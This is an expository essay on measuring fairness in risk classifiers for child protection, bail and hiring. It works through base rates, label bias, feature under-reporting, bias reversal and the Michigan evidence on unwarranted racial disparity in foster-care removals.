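If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different p, their flagged shares can match only when TPR equals FPR, which means the classifier is guessing. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary bank, where a third of 6,000 experienced workers repay their mortgages on time but only a tenth of 2,000 young workers do. A classifier satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds if it selects, for example, 30% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would not in each group, but the bank could get the same result from a lottery.

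Bell and colleagues point out that agencies rarely need exact equality. On five real datasets, they found that many models could keep the gaps between groups small on several measures at once, even when base rates differed moderately. In the example of the two groups, suppose the classifier has a PPV of 52.5% and a TPR of 47.5% in the first group, and a PPV of 47.5% and a TPR of 52.5% in the second. The false positive rates are then 10.7% and 6.4%, so none of the three measures differs by more than five percentage points. However, the agency finds fewer of the families in need: about 95 instead of 120 in the first group, and 52 or 53 instead of 60 in the second.

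### One threshold and different hit rates

Error rates can also differ when base rates are identical. Suppose an agency estimates risk accurately and investigates every family whose risk is at least 30%.

| 1,000 families in each group | Group one | Group two |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk families | 200 with a 40% risk | 100 with a 75% risk |
| Other families, with a 5% risk | 800 | 900 |
| Families truly in need | 120 | 120 |
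| Share of investigations that find need | 40% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 13.6% | 2.8% |

An agency can apply the same risk threshold to everyone and still find nothing in 60% of its investigations in group one, compared with 25% in group two. An auditor who concluded from these rates that the agency investigates group one on weaker grounds would be mistaken. The rates are averages over all investigated families, but the threshold can be seen only in the marginal ones, those whose risk is barely high enough for an investigation. Statisticians call this problem *infra-marginality*.

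Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that removing such gaps often means treating low-risk people as high-risk, or the reverse. The agency in this example would have to investigate another 100 of group two's families with a 5% risk to raise that group's false positive rate to 13.6%. It would find five families in need and needlessly disturb the other 95.

The same problem affects evidence about real caseworkers. Drake and colleagues (2023) examined what happened after a report, adjusting for the child's age and sex, the type of maltreatment, who made the report and local incomes. By 2017, Black children had 18% lower odds than white children of a substantiated finding, and 22% lower odds of entering foster care. The researchers see no sign in these results that caseworkers add to the racial gap. A critic could say that people report Black families on weaker evidence, so fewer of the reports are substantiated.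 Either could be right, because an average over all reports does not show what standard reporters or investigators apply to borderline families.

### Small groups and rare outcomes

Some gaps are only noise. In a trial of home visits to low-income women, which Drake and colleagues discuss in their paper on surveillance, 5 of the 67 children in the programme (7.5%) had maltreatment reports by the end, compared with 1 of the 44 outside it (2.3%). Children in the programme therefore seem more than three times as likely to have a report.

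The standard error of the difference between two proportions is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. With these numbers it comes to 3.92 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the difference is 5.2 ± 7.7 points, or anything from −2.5 to 12.9. The data are compatible with the programme having no effect, or even reducing reports. (The formula is crude when one group has a single case, but an exact test also finds no significant difference, with p = 0.4.) The same percentages would need about 130 children in each group before the interval excluded zero.

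Three of the five reports in the programme came from the home visitors' own concerns. A later review compared those three with the other two and estimated a surveillance effect of 150%, but five children are weak evidence for an effect that large.

Fairness audits have this problem whenever the group is small or the outcome is rare. With Allegheny County's 21 deaths and near-deaths, for example, moving one child from one racial group to another would change each group's share by about five percentage points. Checking many subgroups adds to the risk. If auditors make 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap when none exists.

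Small samples can also obscure real gaps, and missing a gap in need can make accurate labels look biased. The National Incidence Study is meant to estimate all maltreatment in the United States, reported or not. Many people took its first three waves to mean that Black and white children were maltreated at similar rates. Agencies recorded maltreatment nearly twice as often for Black children, which seemed to prove that the agencies were over-recording it. The fourth wave then estimated the true Black rate at 1.73 times the white rate, close to the recorded ratio of 1.84. Drake and colleagues note that the study's estimates by race generally have wide confidence intervals, so the earlier waves' failure to find a difference was never good evidence that the rates were equal. For the same reason, the fourth wave cannot settle the question in their favour.

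### A model that exaggerates its own labels

A model can also widen a small gap in its labels. Kern, Bach and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, built models to predict which newly unemployed people in Germany would stay unemployed for more than a year, so that the employment service could offer them extra support. They trained the models on records from 2010 to 2015 and tested them on 89,710 periods of unemployment that began in 2016. The 157 features included age, education and work history, but not gender or nationality.

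In 2016, 12.8% of periods of unemployment lasted more than a year. The table shows how the most accurate model changed the gaps between groups, in percentage points.

| | Women compared with men | Non-Germans compared with Germans |
|---|---|---|
| Actual long-term unemployment | +1 | −2 |
| Flagged, if the service supports the top 10% of risk scores | +3 | −6 |
| Flagged, if it supports the top 25% | +7 | −12 |
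| Flagged, if it supports the middle 50% | −3 | +23 |

A two-point gap in the labels became a twelve-point gap in who would get help. This can happen in an extreme, invented case where, as in the example of the 2,000 families, the features identify only each person's group. Everyone's score is then their group's average risk, which is 14% in the first group and 12% in the second. If the groups are the same size and the service supports the top half of scores, it will help everybody in the first group and nobody in the second. More informative features usually make the exaggeration much smaller.

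The last row of the table shows how much the gap between Germans and non-Germans depends on whom the service chooses to support. Non-Germans were 12 points less likely than Germans to score in the top quarter and 23 points more likely to score in the middle half, so they must have been 11 points less likely to score in the bottom quarter. The service could therefore favour either group with the same model and labels by changing which score range it targets.

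Part of the gap reflected education. Among people with a high-school diploma, the gap between non-Germans and Germans in the top quarter was 7 points instead of 12. Training only on 2015 data, which might have contained less of any older discrimination, made little difference.

These labels are better than most in social services because they are based on how long someone was registered as unemployed, not on a caseworker's opinion. But a registered period can end because somebody stops contacting the employment service, so if non-Germans do this more often, the records will understate their long-term unemployment. Even so, the 12-point gap is a very poor measure of bias in the labels, which differed by only two points. The model would still direct help away from non-Germans, but correcting the labels is not the obvious way to fix that.

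### Fuller records for people who use public services

Sometimes the problem is in the features. Government agencies in the United States often hold medical claims for people on Medicaid but not for people with private insurance. A missing claim can therefore mean that a person had no treatment or that a private insurer paid for it. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024) call this *differential feature under-reporting* in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*. They quote Eubanks's criticism that the Allegheny tool, by relying on such data, "unfairly targets low-income families for child welfare scrutiny".

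Suppose there are 1,000 publicly insured families and 1,000 privately insured ones. In each group, 200 families include a parent who has had psychiatric treatment. A quarter of those families are in need, compared with 5% of the others, so each group contains 90 families in need. The county has treatment records for all 200 families with a treated parent in the publicly insured group, but for only 50 of the 200 in the privately insured group.

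The training data include 150 treated families with no record of treatment. They make untreated families look riskier than they are, so the model assigns a risk of 6.7% instead of 5% to families without a record. Families with a record correctly get 25%. When the county uses the model, those 150 privately insured families get a score of 6.7%. If the county investigates everyone with a score of 25%, it will investigate 20% of the publicly insured families and 5% of the privately insured, although the two groups have equal need and every label is correct.

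The labels in this case contain no errors, so correcting them would achieve nothing. The problem could easily be mistaken for label bias because both come from administrative records and make people who depend on public services look worse than other people with the same needs. The gap would also appear as a racial one, because Black families are more often poor.

Akpinar and colleagues found that under-reporting can narrow gaps in theory but usually widened them in realistic data. Standard methods for missing data generally fail because they require knowing which entries are missing, and here a missing entry looks the same as a true zero. Even giving the model the true relationship between treatment and risk could make results worse, because the model would still apply it to incomplete records. Methods designed for under-reporting had some success.

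Complete features can also mislead if they mean different things for different groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel note, for example, that when a man and a woman have much the same criminal record, the woman usually poses a lower risk of later violence. A model that ignores gender can therefore overstate women's risk even if it learns from perfect labels, so some places, including Wisconsin, use separate risk tools for women and men.

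### When the recorded base rates are wrong

Base rates can explain a gap only if they are correct, and they usually come from the agency's own decisions. In the example with base rates of 20% and 10%, suppose that only 100 families in the first group were in need, the same number as in the second, and that staff wrongly recorded another 100 as in need. The classifier flags 240 families in the first group, of whom 120 are recorded as in need. If half of those 120 were wrongly recorded, only 60 of the flagged families are in need. The other 180 are false positives, which is 20% of the 900 families not in need.

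An auditor working from the records would still calculate a false positive rate of 15% for the first group and 6.7% for the second, and would use the formula to attribute the whole gap to the difference in need. The true rates would be 20% and 6.7%, and the groups would not differ in need. The formula is valid in both cases, but it takes p as given.

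## The view that a classifier can be fairer than the decisions in its data

Two arguments support the view that a classifier can be fairer than the decisions in its data. One is that prejudice in choosing whom to investigate can lower a classifier's risk estimates for the group that staff treated worse. The other is that a classifier trained on many people's decisions doesn't reproduce the moods and quirks that make individual decisions inconsistent. Both arguments are compatible with the staff having been biased.

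### How a prejudiced search changes the data

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) examines the common belief that a classifier trained on biased decisions must inherit the bias. In the paper's model, a police officer decides which pedestrians to search for contraband, and a data scientist trains a classifier on the results.

The officer knows some things that go into the record (X), such as the pedestrian's age and the time and place of the stop. The officer also notices things that are not recorded (U), such as how the pedestrian behaves. The officer uses both X and U to estimate the chance that the pedestrian is carrying contraband (Y = 1).

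Finding contraband is worth 1 to the officer and each search costs c. A prejudiced officer also gets an extra payoff, τ, from searching a Black person. If A is 1 for Black pedestrians and 0 for white ones, the officer makes a search (D = 1) when

P(Y = 1 | X, U, A) ≥ c − τA

A larger τ therefore means that the officer searches Black people on weaker suspicion.

The data scientist never sees U and sees Y only for the people the officer searched, so the labels are selective. The classifier learns P(Y = 1 | X, A, D = 1), the share of searches that found contraband among people with the same recorded features.

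Rambachan and Roth prove that as τ rises, the classifier's risk estimates for Black people fall or stay the same, while those for white people do not change. They call this *bias reversal*. To see why it happens, let μ be the average risk among people with a given X and A, and let V be the amount by which the unrecorded information moves one person's risk above or below μ. The officer searches people whose V is at least c − τA − μ, so the classifier learns

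μ + the average V of the people searched

A more prejudiced officer sets a lower bar for searching Black people, so the Black people searched have a lower average V. If τ is as large as c, the officer searches every Black person, their V averages zero, and the classifier learns their true risk. Its estimates for white people stay too high because the officer searches only those who seem suspicious.

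### The same mechanism at a child-abuse hotline

Suppose a hotline receives 1,000 calls about each of two groups. All the calls look identical on file, but the screeners can hear how the caller sounds. In each group, 200 callers sound alarmed, and half of the families they call about are in need. Another 300 sound concerned, and 20% of those families are in need. The other 500 sound unsure, and 4% of those families are in need. Each group therefore has 180 families in need.

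For group one, screeners refer a call for investigation only when they put the risk at 30% or more. They refer the 200 alarmed calls, and investigators find 100 families in need. For group two the threshold is 10%, so screeners refer 500 calls, and investigators find 160 families in need. The table shows what a classifier would learn from these records with three different labels.

| What the classifier predicts | Training data | Group one | Group two |
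|---|---|---|---|
| Need found by the investigator | Investigated calls only | 50% | 32% |
| The screener's decision to investigate | All calls | 20% | 50% |
| Need found, with uninvestigated calls counted as "no need" | All calls | 10% | 16% |
| *True share in need* | | *18%* | *18%* |

The group that screeners treated more harshly looks safer with the first label and more dangerous with the other two. Rambachan and Roth prove more generally that estimates for the disfavoured group rise with the screeners' prejudice when the label is the decision itself, or when people whom nobody investigated count as negative.

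The scores in the first row would lead to unfair decisions. If the agency investigated everyone with a score above 40%, it would investigate all of group one and none of group two, although their need is equal. Rambachan and Roth claim only that more prejudice makes the classifier more favourable to the disfavoured group than it would otherwise be. That group may still have higher scores if its true risk is higher.

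Leaving out group membership also changes the result. A classifier that could not tell the groups apart would give every call in the example a risk of 37% (260 families in need out of 700 investigated). In general, the omission can move the gap in either direction. If other features reveal race almost perfectly, bias reversal still happens, so the proxies for race that worry holders of the first view would help the disfavoured group here.

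Rambachan and Roth demonstrated the effect with records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which include over 350,000 searches. They treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as the unrecorded information, then discarded the results of the less promising searches, with a lower bar for keeping those of Black pedestrians. They kept the results of half the searches each time, but raised Black pedestrians' share of that half from 80% to 95%. As that share rose, fewer Black pedestrians were in the top half of predicted risk when the label was contraband found in a search, and more were with the other two labels. They simulated the prejudice and assumed the contraband records were correct, so this tests the mechanism, not the New York police.

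Bias reversal also occurs when prejudice leaves fewer members of a group with labels. A manager who hires only outstanding Black applicants creates records in which Black employees perform unusually well, and a classifier trained on those records will favour Black applicants. Similarly, if investigators remove Black children from home too readily, the Black children who stay are the safer ones, and a classifier that predicts later maltreatment at home will underestimate the risk to Black children. But this effect is probably small because removals are rare. If 20% of a group's children would be maltreated at home and investigators removed 3.5% of the group, which is Michigan's rate, the recorded rate would fall only to 17.1%, even if every removed child would have been maltreated.

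A large reversal is still an error. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) compared two classifiers that a firm might build from a prejudiced manager's records, one predicting whether the people hired were qualified and the other predicting whom the manager would hire. The first earned the firm more when the manager's prejudice was mild, and the second when it was severe. This is probably because a very prejudiced manager hires only exceptional members of the group he or she is prejudiced against, so the first classifier greatly overrates that group's ordinary applicants.

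### Which social-service labels meet the condition

Bias reversal requires staff to record outcomes correctly, even if they choose unfairly whom to investigate. This is plausible for contraband, because whether someone is carrying it is a matter of fact, although officers can plant evidence or ignore it.

Few labels in social services are as clean. A benefits agency might come close if it checked selected claimants against payroll records, used undeclared wages as the label and trained only on the claimants it had checked. If it instead counted unchecked claimants as honest, the labels would reflect any bias in whom it chose to check.

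Child-protection labels that depend on a screener's decision have the same problem. These labels include the screening decision itself, substantiated findings if the developer codes screened-out calls as negative, and the new investigations that Baron and colleagues use as a proxy.

The same thing happens in medicine when records treat untested patients as healthy, a problem that *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) analyses. If 10% of each of two groups are ill, and doctors test 80% of one group and 40% of the other at random, the records will list 8% and 4% as ill, even if the tests are perfectly accurate. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) notes that a model trained only on tested patients could recover the true risk. But this works only if nothing outside the record influenced whom doctors tested. Otherwise the estimates will be wrong, as they were for the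 hotline's investigated calls.

The direction of bias is harder to determine in findings and removals among investigated families, because one person selects the case and another judges it. The second version of the Allegheny tool, for example, was trained on removals among investigated children. If screeners sent weaker reports about Black families for investigation, fewer of those reports would end in removal, which would lower Black children's scores. If investigators also removed Black children more readily at equal need, that would raise their scores. No one can tell from the records alone which bias is stronger.

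The hotline example shows roughly how much biased judgement it would take to cancel the reversal. Suppose investigators recognise every family in need but also wrongly substantiate some allegations against group two. To raise that group's rate from 32% to 50%, they would have to wrongly substantiate allegations against 90 of the 340 investigated families that are not in need, or about 26%. With fewer mistakes, group two would still look safer than group one. An error rate of 26% in one group and zero in the other would be extreme, but the example also assumes extreme selection.

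### Averaging out inconsistency

The argument about inconsistency is best known from research on bail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, 2018) trained a model to predict misconduct before trial, using data on defendants whom judges had released. Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. But courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers could therefore start with the defendants whom lenient judges had released and use the model to select which of them to detain to match a stricter judge's release rate.

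"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" reports that a model could be more accurate than judges and also reduce racial disparities. Mullainathan, a coauthor, has since described how judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones. He has also described how the same judge treats similar cases differently from day to day, an inconsistency that a model avoids because it gives the same answer whenever it has the same inputs.

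Whether consistency also removes bias depends on what the decision-makers have in common. Suppose screener j investigates calls with features x from group a at the rate

p(x) + b(a) + e(j)

where p(x) is the rate for unbiased staff, b(a) is a bias that all the screeners share and e(j) is one screener's quirk. If the quirks average zero, a classifier trained on everyone's decisions learns p(x) + b(a). The quirks are gone and the shared bias is intact.

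When only a few screeners are prejudiced, the classifier still spreads their prejudice across the whole group. If one screener in ten investigates group two's families 30 percentage points more often, the group's average investigation rate is 3 points too high, and the classifier will add those 3 points to its prediction for every family in it. This helps families whose calls the prejudiced screener would have answered and slightly harms the rest.

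Turning such an estimate into a yes-or-no recommendation can erase or magnify the bias. Suppose screeners investigate 20% of minor calls about group one and 30% of those about group two. A classifier that recommends an investigation only when its estimate is above 50% will recommend none, and the gap disappears. If screeners instead investigated 60% of group two's minor calls, the classifier would recommend investigating all of group two's and none of group one's, and a 40-point gap would become a 100-point gap.

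In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) derives a similar result for a classifier that learns from outcomes. A recruiter chooses which of two candidates to interview. The stronger candidate would pass with probability p₁ and the weaker with probability p₀. The recruiter is prejudiced in favour of the weaker candidate's group but, because of random influences such as mood, picks the stronger candidate with probability q, which is at most a half. A candidate is recorded as a 1 only if they were interviewed and passed. The classifier therefore compares q × p₁ with (1 − q) × p₀ and always picks the type with the higher figure.

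If p₁ is 60% and p₀ is 30%, the classifier picks the stronger candidate whenever q is above a third. If a recruiter picks that candidate 40% of the time, the stronger candidate is picked and succeeds in 24% of cases and the weaker one in 18%, so the classifier always picks the stronger. If q is 25%, the figures are 15% and 22.5%, and the stronger candidate, who used to get a quarter of the interviews, now gets none. The recruiter's inconsistency helps because it occasionally gives the disfavoured candidate a chance to succeed.

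However, if the candidates are equally strong, q would have to be above a half, which never happens with a prejudiced recruiter. Inconsistency can rescue a better candidate from prejudice but not an equally good one. This is a serious limitation in child protection, where the complaint is precisely that agencies treat families with equal need unequally. Cowgill also finds that if interviewers mark the disfavoured group down severely enough, no amount of inconsistency in selection will correct the bias. (A hiring experiment in the same paper did favour the classifier, which selected more non-traditional candidates who also did better at interview.)

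Judges in New York seem to share some bias. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to unequal treatment of people with the same risk of misconduct. A classifier trained to imitate the average judge would reproduce that part of the gap.

### Tests on bail and hiring records

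A model that predicts defendants' misconduct instead of judges' decisions should, in theory, allow bias reversal. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, tested such a model on 595,186 New York cases. They trained it on released defendants, without race as a feature, and had it recommend releasing 73% of defendants, the share the judges released. To estimate how much misconduct detained defendants would have committed if released, they compared the 268 judges and extrapolated from the lenient ones to an imaginary judge who releases everyone.

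Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the model recommended release 7.9 percentage points less often for Black people than for white people. This does not contradict Rambachan and Roth, since the gap might have been larger if the judges had been unbiased, but it means any reversal was too weak to produce equal treatment.

Part of the gap may reflect unequal base rates, since the researchers estimated that 43.6% of Black defendants and 34.6% of white defendants would commit misconduct if released. But misconduct included rearrest, which depends on the police as well as the defendant, so the outcome may not meet the condition for bias reversal.

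The features contributed too. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), a conventional model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points higher than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. For a model that adds up weighted features, this gap is

Δ = Σ Γₖβₖ

where Γₖ is the difference between the groups in feature k at equal misconduct potential, and βₖ is the weight the model gives that feature. If Black defendants had on average half a prior conviction more than equally risky white defendants, and each conviction added 4 points, convictions alone would contribute 2 points to the gap. Nearly all the features the researchers examined raised Black defendants' scores in this way. The number of earlier reports about a child, which the Allegheny tool uses, could do the same if people report Black families more readily, even if every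 label were correct.

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) trained a model on people whom a large company had interviewed, to predict which applicants the company would hire. Using it to choose interviewees would have cut the share who were Black or Hispanic from 9.4% to 4.2%. Bias reversal requires staff to select on useful information that never reaches the file, and these screeners apparently had none, since applicants chosen by strict screeners did no better than those chosen by lenient ones. The label was also partly the company's decision, because only people who received and accepted an offer counted as successes.

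A model designed to give interviews to applicants about whom its predictions were uncertain would have raised the share to 24.3%. About 27% of the applicants it selected would have been hired, compared with 32% for the first model and 10% for the human screeners. An employer can experiment like this by accepting some wasted interviews, but a child-protection agency would have to investigate families it had little reason to suspect.

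Hotline screeners probably have useful unrecorded information, since they talk to the caller, while a recruiter at this stage sees little more than a résumé. This makes bias reversal more plausible in child protection than in hiring. It also means a classifier working only from the file would lack information that helped the screeners recognise children in danger.

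## Are recorded decisions unequal when need is equal? Evidence from child protection

Inherited bias, bias reversal and real differences in need can all produce a gap between groups in an agency's records. To tell these causes apart, we need to know whether staff treat children differently when they face the same risk. The best evidence comes from Michigan, where Baron and colleagues estimated the unwarranted disparity, which is the difference in decisions about Black and white children with equal true need.

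### Why raw gaps and statistical controls both mislead

In the Michigan data, 2.6% of hotline calls about Black children ended in foster care, compared with 1.7% of calls about white children. Because this raw gap does not adjust for need, it overstates unequal treatment if the Black children were at greater risk and understates it if they were at less risk. This problem is called *omitted-variable bias*.

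The usual remedy is a regression that compares children with the same recorded characteristics, such as age, type of allegation and family income. It cannot adjust for anything missing from the file, and it can also hide discrimination. Suppose investigators look into 1,000 families in each of two groups. In both groups, 10% of children are at risk, regardless of family income. Investigators ignore risk and remove children from 6% of poor families and 2% of the rest. If group one has 600 poor families and group two has 200, investigators remove children from 44 families in group one and 28 in group two. Adjusting for income removes this gap, even though children in the two groups are equally at risk.

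The two groups have equal need, but group one has over 50% more children removed. A regression that controls for poverty would find no gap, because poor families fare the same in both groups. This is *included-variable bias*, which occurs when an analyst controls for the variable through which the unequal treatment happens. But if poverty did raise the risk to children, leaving it out would also be a mistake.

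Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, propose using all the recorded characteristics to estimate each person's risk, then controlling only for that estimate. In the example, poverty would not affect the estimate, so the gap would remain visible. The method still works only if the file contains most of what matters about risk, which is doubtful when an investigator has visited the family's home and may have seen things the file doesn't record.

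### Officials assigned by rotation

Baron and colleagues addressed this problem by using the way Michigan assigns cases. The hotline's phone system sends each call to the screener who has waited longest, and local offices mostly give each new case to the next investigator in the rotation. Among calls on the same shift, or investigations in the same ZIP code and year, whether a family gets a strict or lenient official is therefore close to chance. The researchers checked this and found that a child's age and the type of allegation strongly predicted the decision, but not how strict the assigned official was.

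The screener data cover 206,570 calls answered by 162 screeners from 2017 to 2019. The investigator data cover 244,576 investigations by 814 investigators from 2008 to 2019. The researchers left out allegations of sexual abuse, which tend to go to experienced staff, and repeat reports within a year, which often go back to the original investigator. Excluding repeat reports is a limitation because it removed about 130,000 of the original 558,000 calls, and an agency's files contain the most information about families with repeated reports.

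Random assignment matters because the records lack outcomes for children who were removed. The researchers count a child as at risk if the agency would open another investigation within six months were the child left at home, which can't be observed for a removed child. If an investigator never removed anybody, the outcome would be known for every child on their caseload, and because cases are assigned almost at random, those children would be representative of the children on other caseloads. The researchers can do without such an investigator if enough investigators remove very few children.

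The invented figures below show how this works. Each group has a lenient, a middling and a strict investigator.

| | Group one | Group two |
|---|---|---|
| Share of children each investigator removes | 2.5%, 5%, 7.5% | 1.5%, 3%, 4.5% |
| Later maltreatment among children left at home | 17%, 16%, 15% | 20.5%, 20%, 19.5% |
| Later maltreatment if nobody were removed (extrapolated) | 18% | 21% |

When investigators remove more children from their homes, the children who remain are at lower risk on average, so the rate of later maltreatment among them falls as the removal rate rises. Extending this trend back to a removal rate of zero gives an estimate of the risk among all investigated children.

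The rest is subtraction. Of 1,000 children in group one, the middling investigator leaves 950 at home, and 152 of them (16%) are later maltreated. Since 180 were at risk, the other 28 must be among the 50 whom the investigator removed. The investigator therefore removed 15.6% of the children at risk (28 of 180) and 2.7% of the rest (22 of 820). The same steps for group two give 7.6% and 1.8%. In symbols, with D = 1 for removal,

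P(D = 1 | Y* = 1, A = a) = 1 − P(D = 0, Y* = 1 | A = a) / P(Y* = 1 | A = a)

The numerator comes straight from the records. Only the denominator needs the extrapolation.

The unwarranted disparity is the average of the 8.0-point gap among children at risk and the 0.9-point gap among other children, weighted by how common each kind of child is. It comes to 2.3 points if the two groups being compared are the same size. The raw gap is only 2 points because investigators remove fewer children from the group at higher risk.

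The extrapolation is short in Michigan because many officials remove almost no children from their homes, and fitting straight and curved lines produced very similar estimates. Applying the same method to bail decisions requires extrapolating much further, since New York judges detained 27% of defendants.

### The disparities in Michigan

| Gap between Black and white children, in percentage points | Raw | After regression controls | At equal risk |
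|---|---|---|---|
| Screener sends the call for investigation | 5.3 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Investigator removes the child | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Call ends in foster care | 0.9 | – | 1.1 |

The last gap, 1.1 percentage points, is 55% of the average rate, because only 2.0% of all calls end in foster care. In both rows where a comparison is possible, the regression controls made the disparity look smaller than it was. The white children in the data were slightly more likely to face another investigation, at an estimated 14.1% compared with 12.9% of the Black children.

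Screeners' decisions had almost nothing to do with this risk. They screened in 63.4% of the calls about Black children at risk and 63.2% of those about other Black children. For white children, the figures were 59.5% and 57.9%. A classifier trained to imitate these screeners would learn more about race than about danger, at least as the researchers measure danger. (An investigation might itself change what happens to a family later. The researchers found no clear sign of this, though their test was imprecise.)

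Investigators could tell the children apart much better. Once a call about a child at risk had been screened in, they removed 13.4% of Black children and 7.6% of white children. Multiplying the two steps gives the share of all at-risk children who entered foster care:

- Black children: 63.4% × 13.4% = 8.5%
- White children: 59.5% × 7.6% = 4.5%

The same multiplication can separate the screeners' contribution from the investigators'. If screeners had treated Black children at risk as they treated white ones, the 8.5% rate would have fallen to 8.0%, so screeners account for half a point of the four-point gap. If investigators had already been treating the two groups equally, equal screening would have removed only 0.3 points. Baron and colleagues did both calculations for all children and attribute 13% to 19% of the disparity to screeners, so fairer screening alone would leave most of it in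 place.

The gap also varied with the investigator's race. Among children at risk, white investigators removed Black children more often than white children, by 8.4 points, while Black investigators removed white children more often, by 5.7 points. Because 86% of the investigators were white, the records mostly reflect their decisions. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers inferred race from investigators' names, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for other characteristics, such as the investigator's sex and whether the county was urban.

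### Which group's labels are wrong

Suppose a developer uses removal as the label, as the Allegheny tool does. The Michigan estimates imply roughly the following errors.

| Per 1,000 investigated children | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| At risk | 155 | 175 |
| At risk and removed | 21 | 13 |
| At risk but left at home | 134 | 162 |
| Not at risk but removed | 25 | 17 |

The label is positive for about 46 Black children and 30 white children, although more of the white children are at risk. A classifier fitted to these labels would rank the two groups' risk in the wrong order.

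This also bears on whether screeners' or investigators' bias affects removal labels more, a question that bias reversal left open. In Michigan, investigators' behaviour had a larger effect than screeners'.

Baron and colleagues suggest that Michigan may be leaving too many white children in dangerous homes, rather than removing too many Black children. Among children at risk, investigators removed Black children at a rate 5.8 percentage points higher than white children. Among the rest, the gap was only 0.8 points and not statistically significant. On this reading, the worst labels are the negative ones in white children's files.

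They support this with earlier Michigan research by Baron and Gross, which found that foster care reduced later maltreatment and criminal convictions among children whose removal depended on which investigator they got. They roughly calculate that cutting removals of Black children to the white rate would widen the racial gap in convictions by age 19 from 2.0 to 2.2 points. They acknowledge that research elsewhere has found worse effects of foster care.

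This reading is less certain than the disparity itself.

The average disparity barely depends on the extrapolation. Even with no assumptions about removed children, the gap in investigators' decisions is between 1.2 and 2.1 percentage points. But how the disparity differs by risk depends heavily on the extrapolation. Of every 1,000 investigated Black children in the records, 139 stayed at home and faced another investigation, and 42 were removed. Investigators removed no at-risk Black children if none of the 42 was at risk, and 23% of them (42 of 181) if all were. For white children, the range is 0 to 15%. Without the extrapolation, the removal rate among children at risk could be anywhere from 15 points higher for white children to 23 points higher for Black children.

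The 0.8-point gap among children not at risk is small, but these children outnumber those at risk by about five to one, so it contributes roughly 0.7 points to the average disparity of 1.7, or about 40%. Being "at risk" of another investigation is also much less serious than the imminent danger that Michigan's policy requires for removal. Only about 3% of Black children and 4% of white children became confirmed victims within six months, so most of the 134 and 162 children counted as missed in the table may have been rightly left at home.

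A developer who wanted to correct the labels would have to choose between adding positive labels for white children and deleting them for Black children, and the disparity does not show which is right. Either change would narrow the gap between the groups' scores, but adding labels would lead to more recommended removals and deleting them would lead to fewer.

Another option is to predict the new investigation instead of the removal. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, simulated this with Michigan's records. When the model removed as many children of each race as investigators had, the gap among children at risk was about 4 percentage points instead of 5.8. Matching those removal rates required a predicted-risk threshold of 24.2% for Black children and 29.9% for white children. Lowering the white threshold to 28.6% closed the gap among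 investigated children, and lowering it to 28.0% also made up for the screeners' earlier decisions.

### Need measured by another investigation

The weakest part of the research is its measure of need, because a new investigation itself depends on a caller and a screener.

Baron and colleagues argue that this makes their estimates too low. If people report Black families more readily, some of the Black children who count as at risk are safer than the white children they are compared with. Investigators should then remove Black children less often, but they remove them more often. The screeners' bias works in the same direction. At the rates above, it would lead to about 9% more investigations of Black families from the same calls.

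A harder objection to answer is that a later investigation may be only loosely related to the danger an investigator sees. If 4.2% of investigated Black children and 3.0% of investigated white children were in imminent danger, and investigators removed exactly those children, nobody would be treated unfairly. But if imminent danger were unrelated to later investigations, the researchers' method would still find a disparity of 1.2 percentage points, because it adjusts for later investigations instead of imminent danger.

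The disparity stayed between 1.4 and 1.6 points when the researchers used other measures, including a confirmed finding of maltreatment and a later removal. White children had the higher risk on every measure. The objection holds only if investigated Black children were in more imminent danger but had less recorded trouble of every kind afterwards. That seems unlikely, though all these measures come from the same agency and could share a flaw. The disparity was 1.8 points both when the original call came from a professional and when it came from someone else, such as a neighbour or relative.

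The method also assumes that officials affect later maltreatment only by removing children. If lenient investigators were better at arranging help, for example, that help would make the children they left at home safer, and the extrapolation would be inaccurate. Such help could have only a limited effect, because investigators recommended services without removal in 6.8% of cases and few families seem to use them. Even if services had the largest possible effect on everyone who used them, about 60% of the families recommended for them would have to use them before the data were compatible with no disparity. In one programme the researchers checked, take-up was 5% to 10%.

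### Beyond Michigan

Federal records do not identify investigators, so nobody can repeat the extrapolation nationally. *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates the disparity under a range of assumptions about removed children. These range from assuming that they would have faced the same risk at home as the children who stayed to assuming that every one of them would have faced another investigation.

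The data cover 23 million investigations in 45 states from 2008 to 2020. Estimates of how much more likely Black children were to enter foster care at equal risk range from 0.17 to 1.66 percentage points, with an average of 1.22. That average is 42% larger than the gap estimated with ordinary regression controls. In eight states, including Florida and Missouri, Black children were less likely to enter foster care at equal risk, so Michigan's result does not necessarily apply to other agencies.

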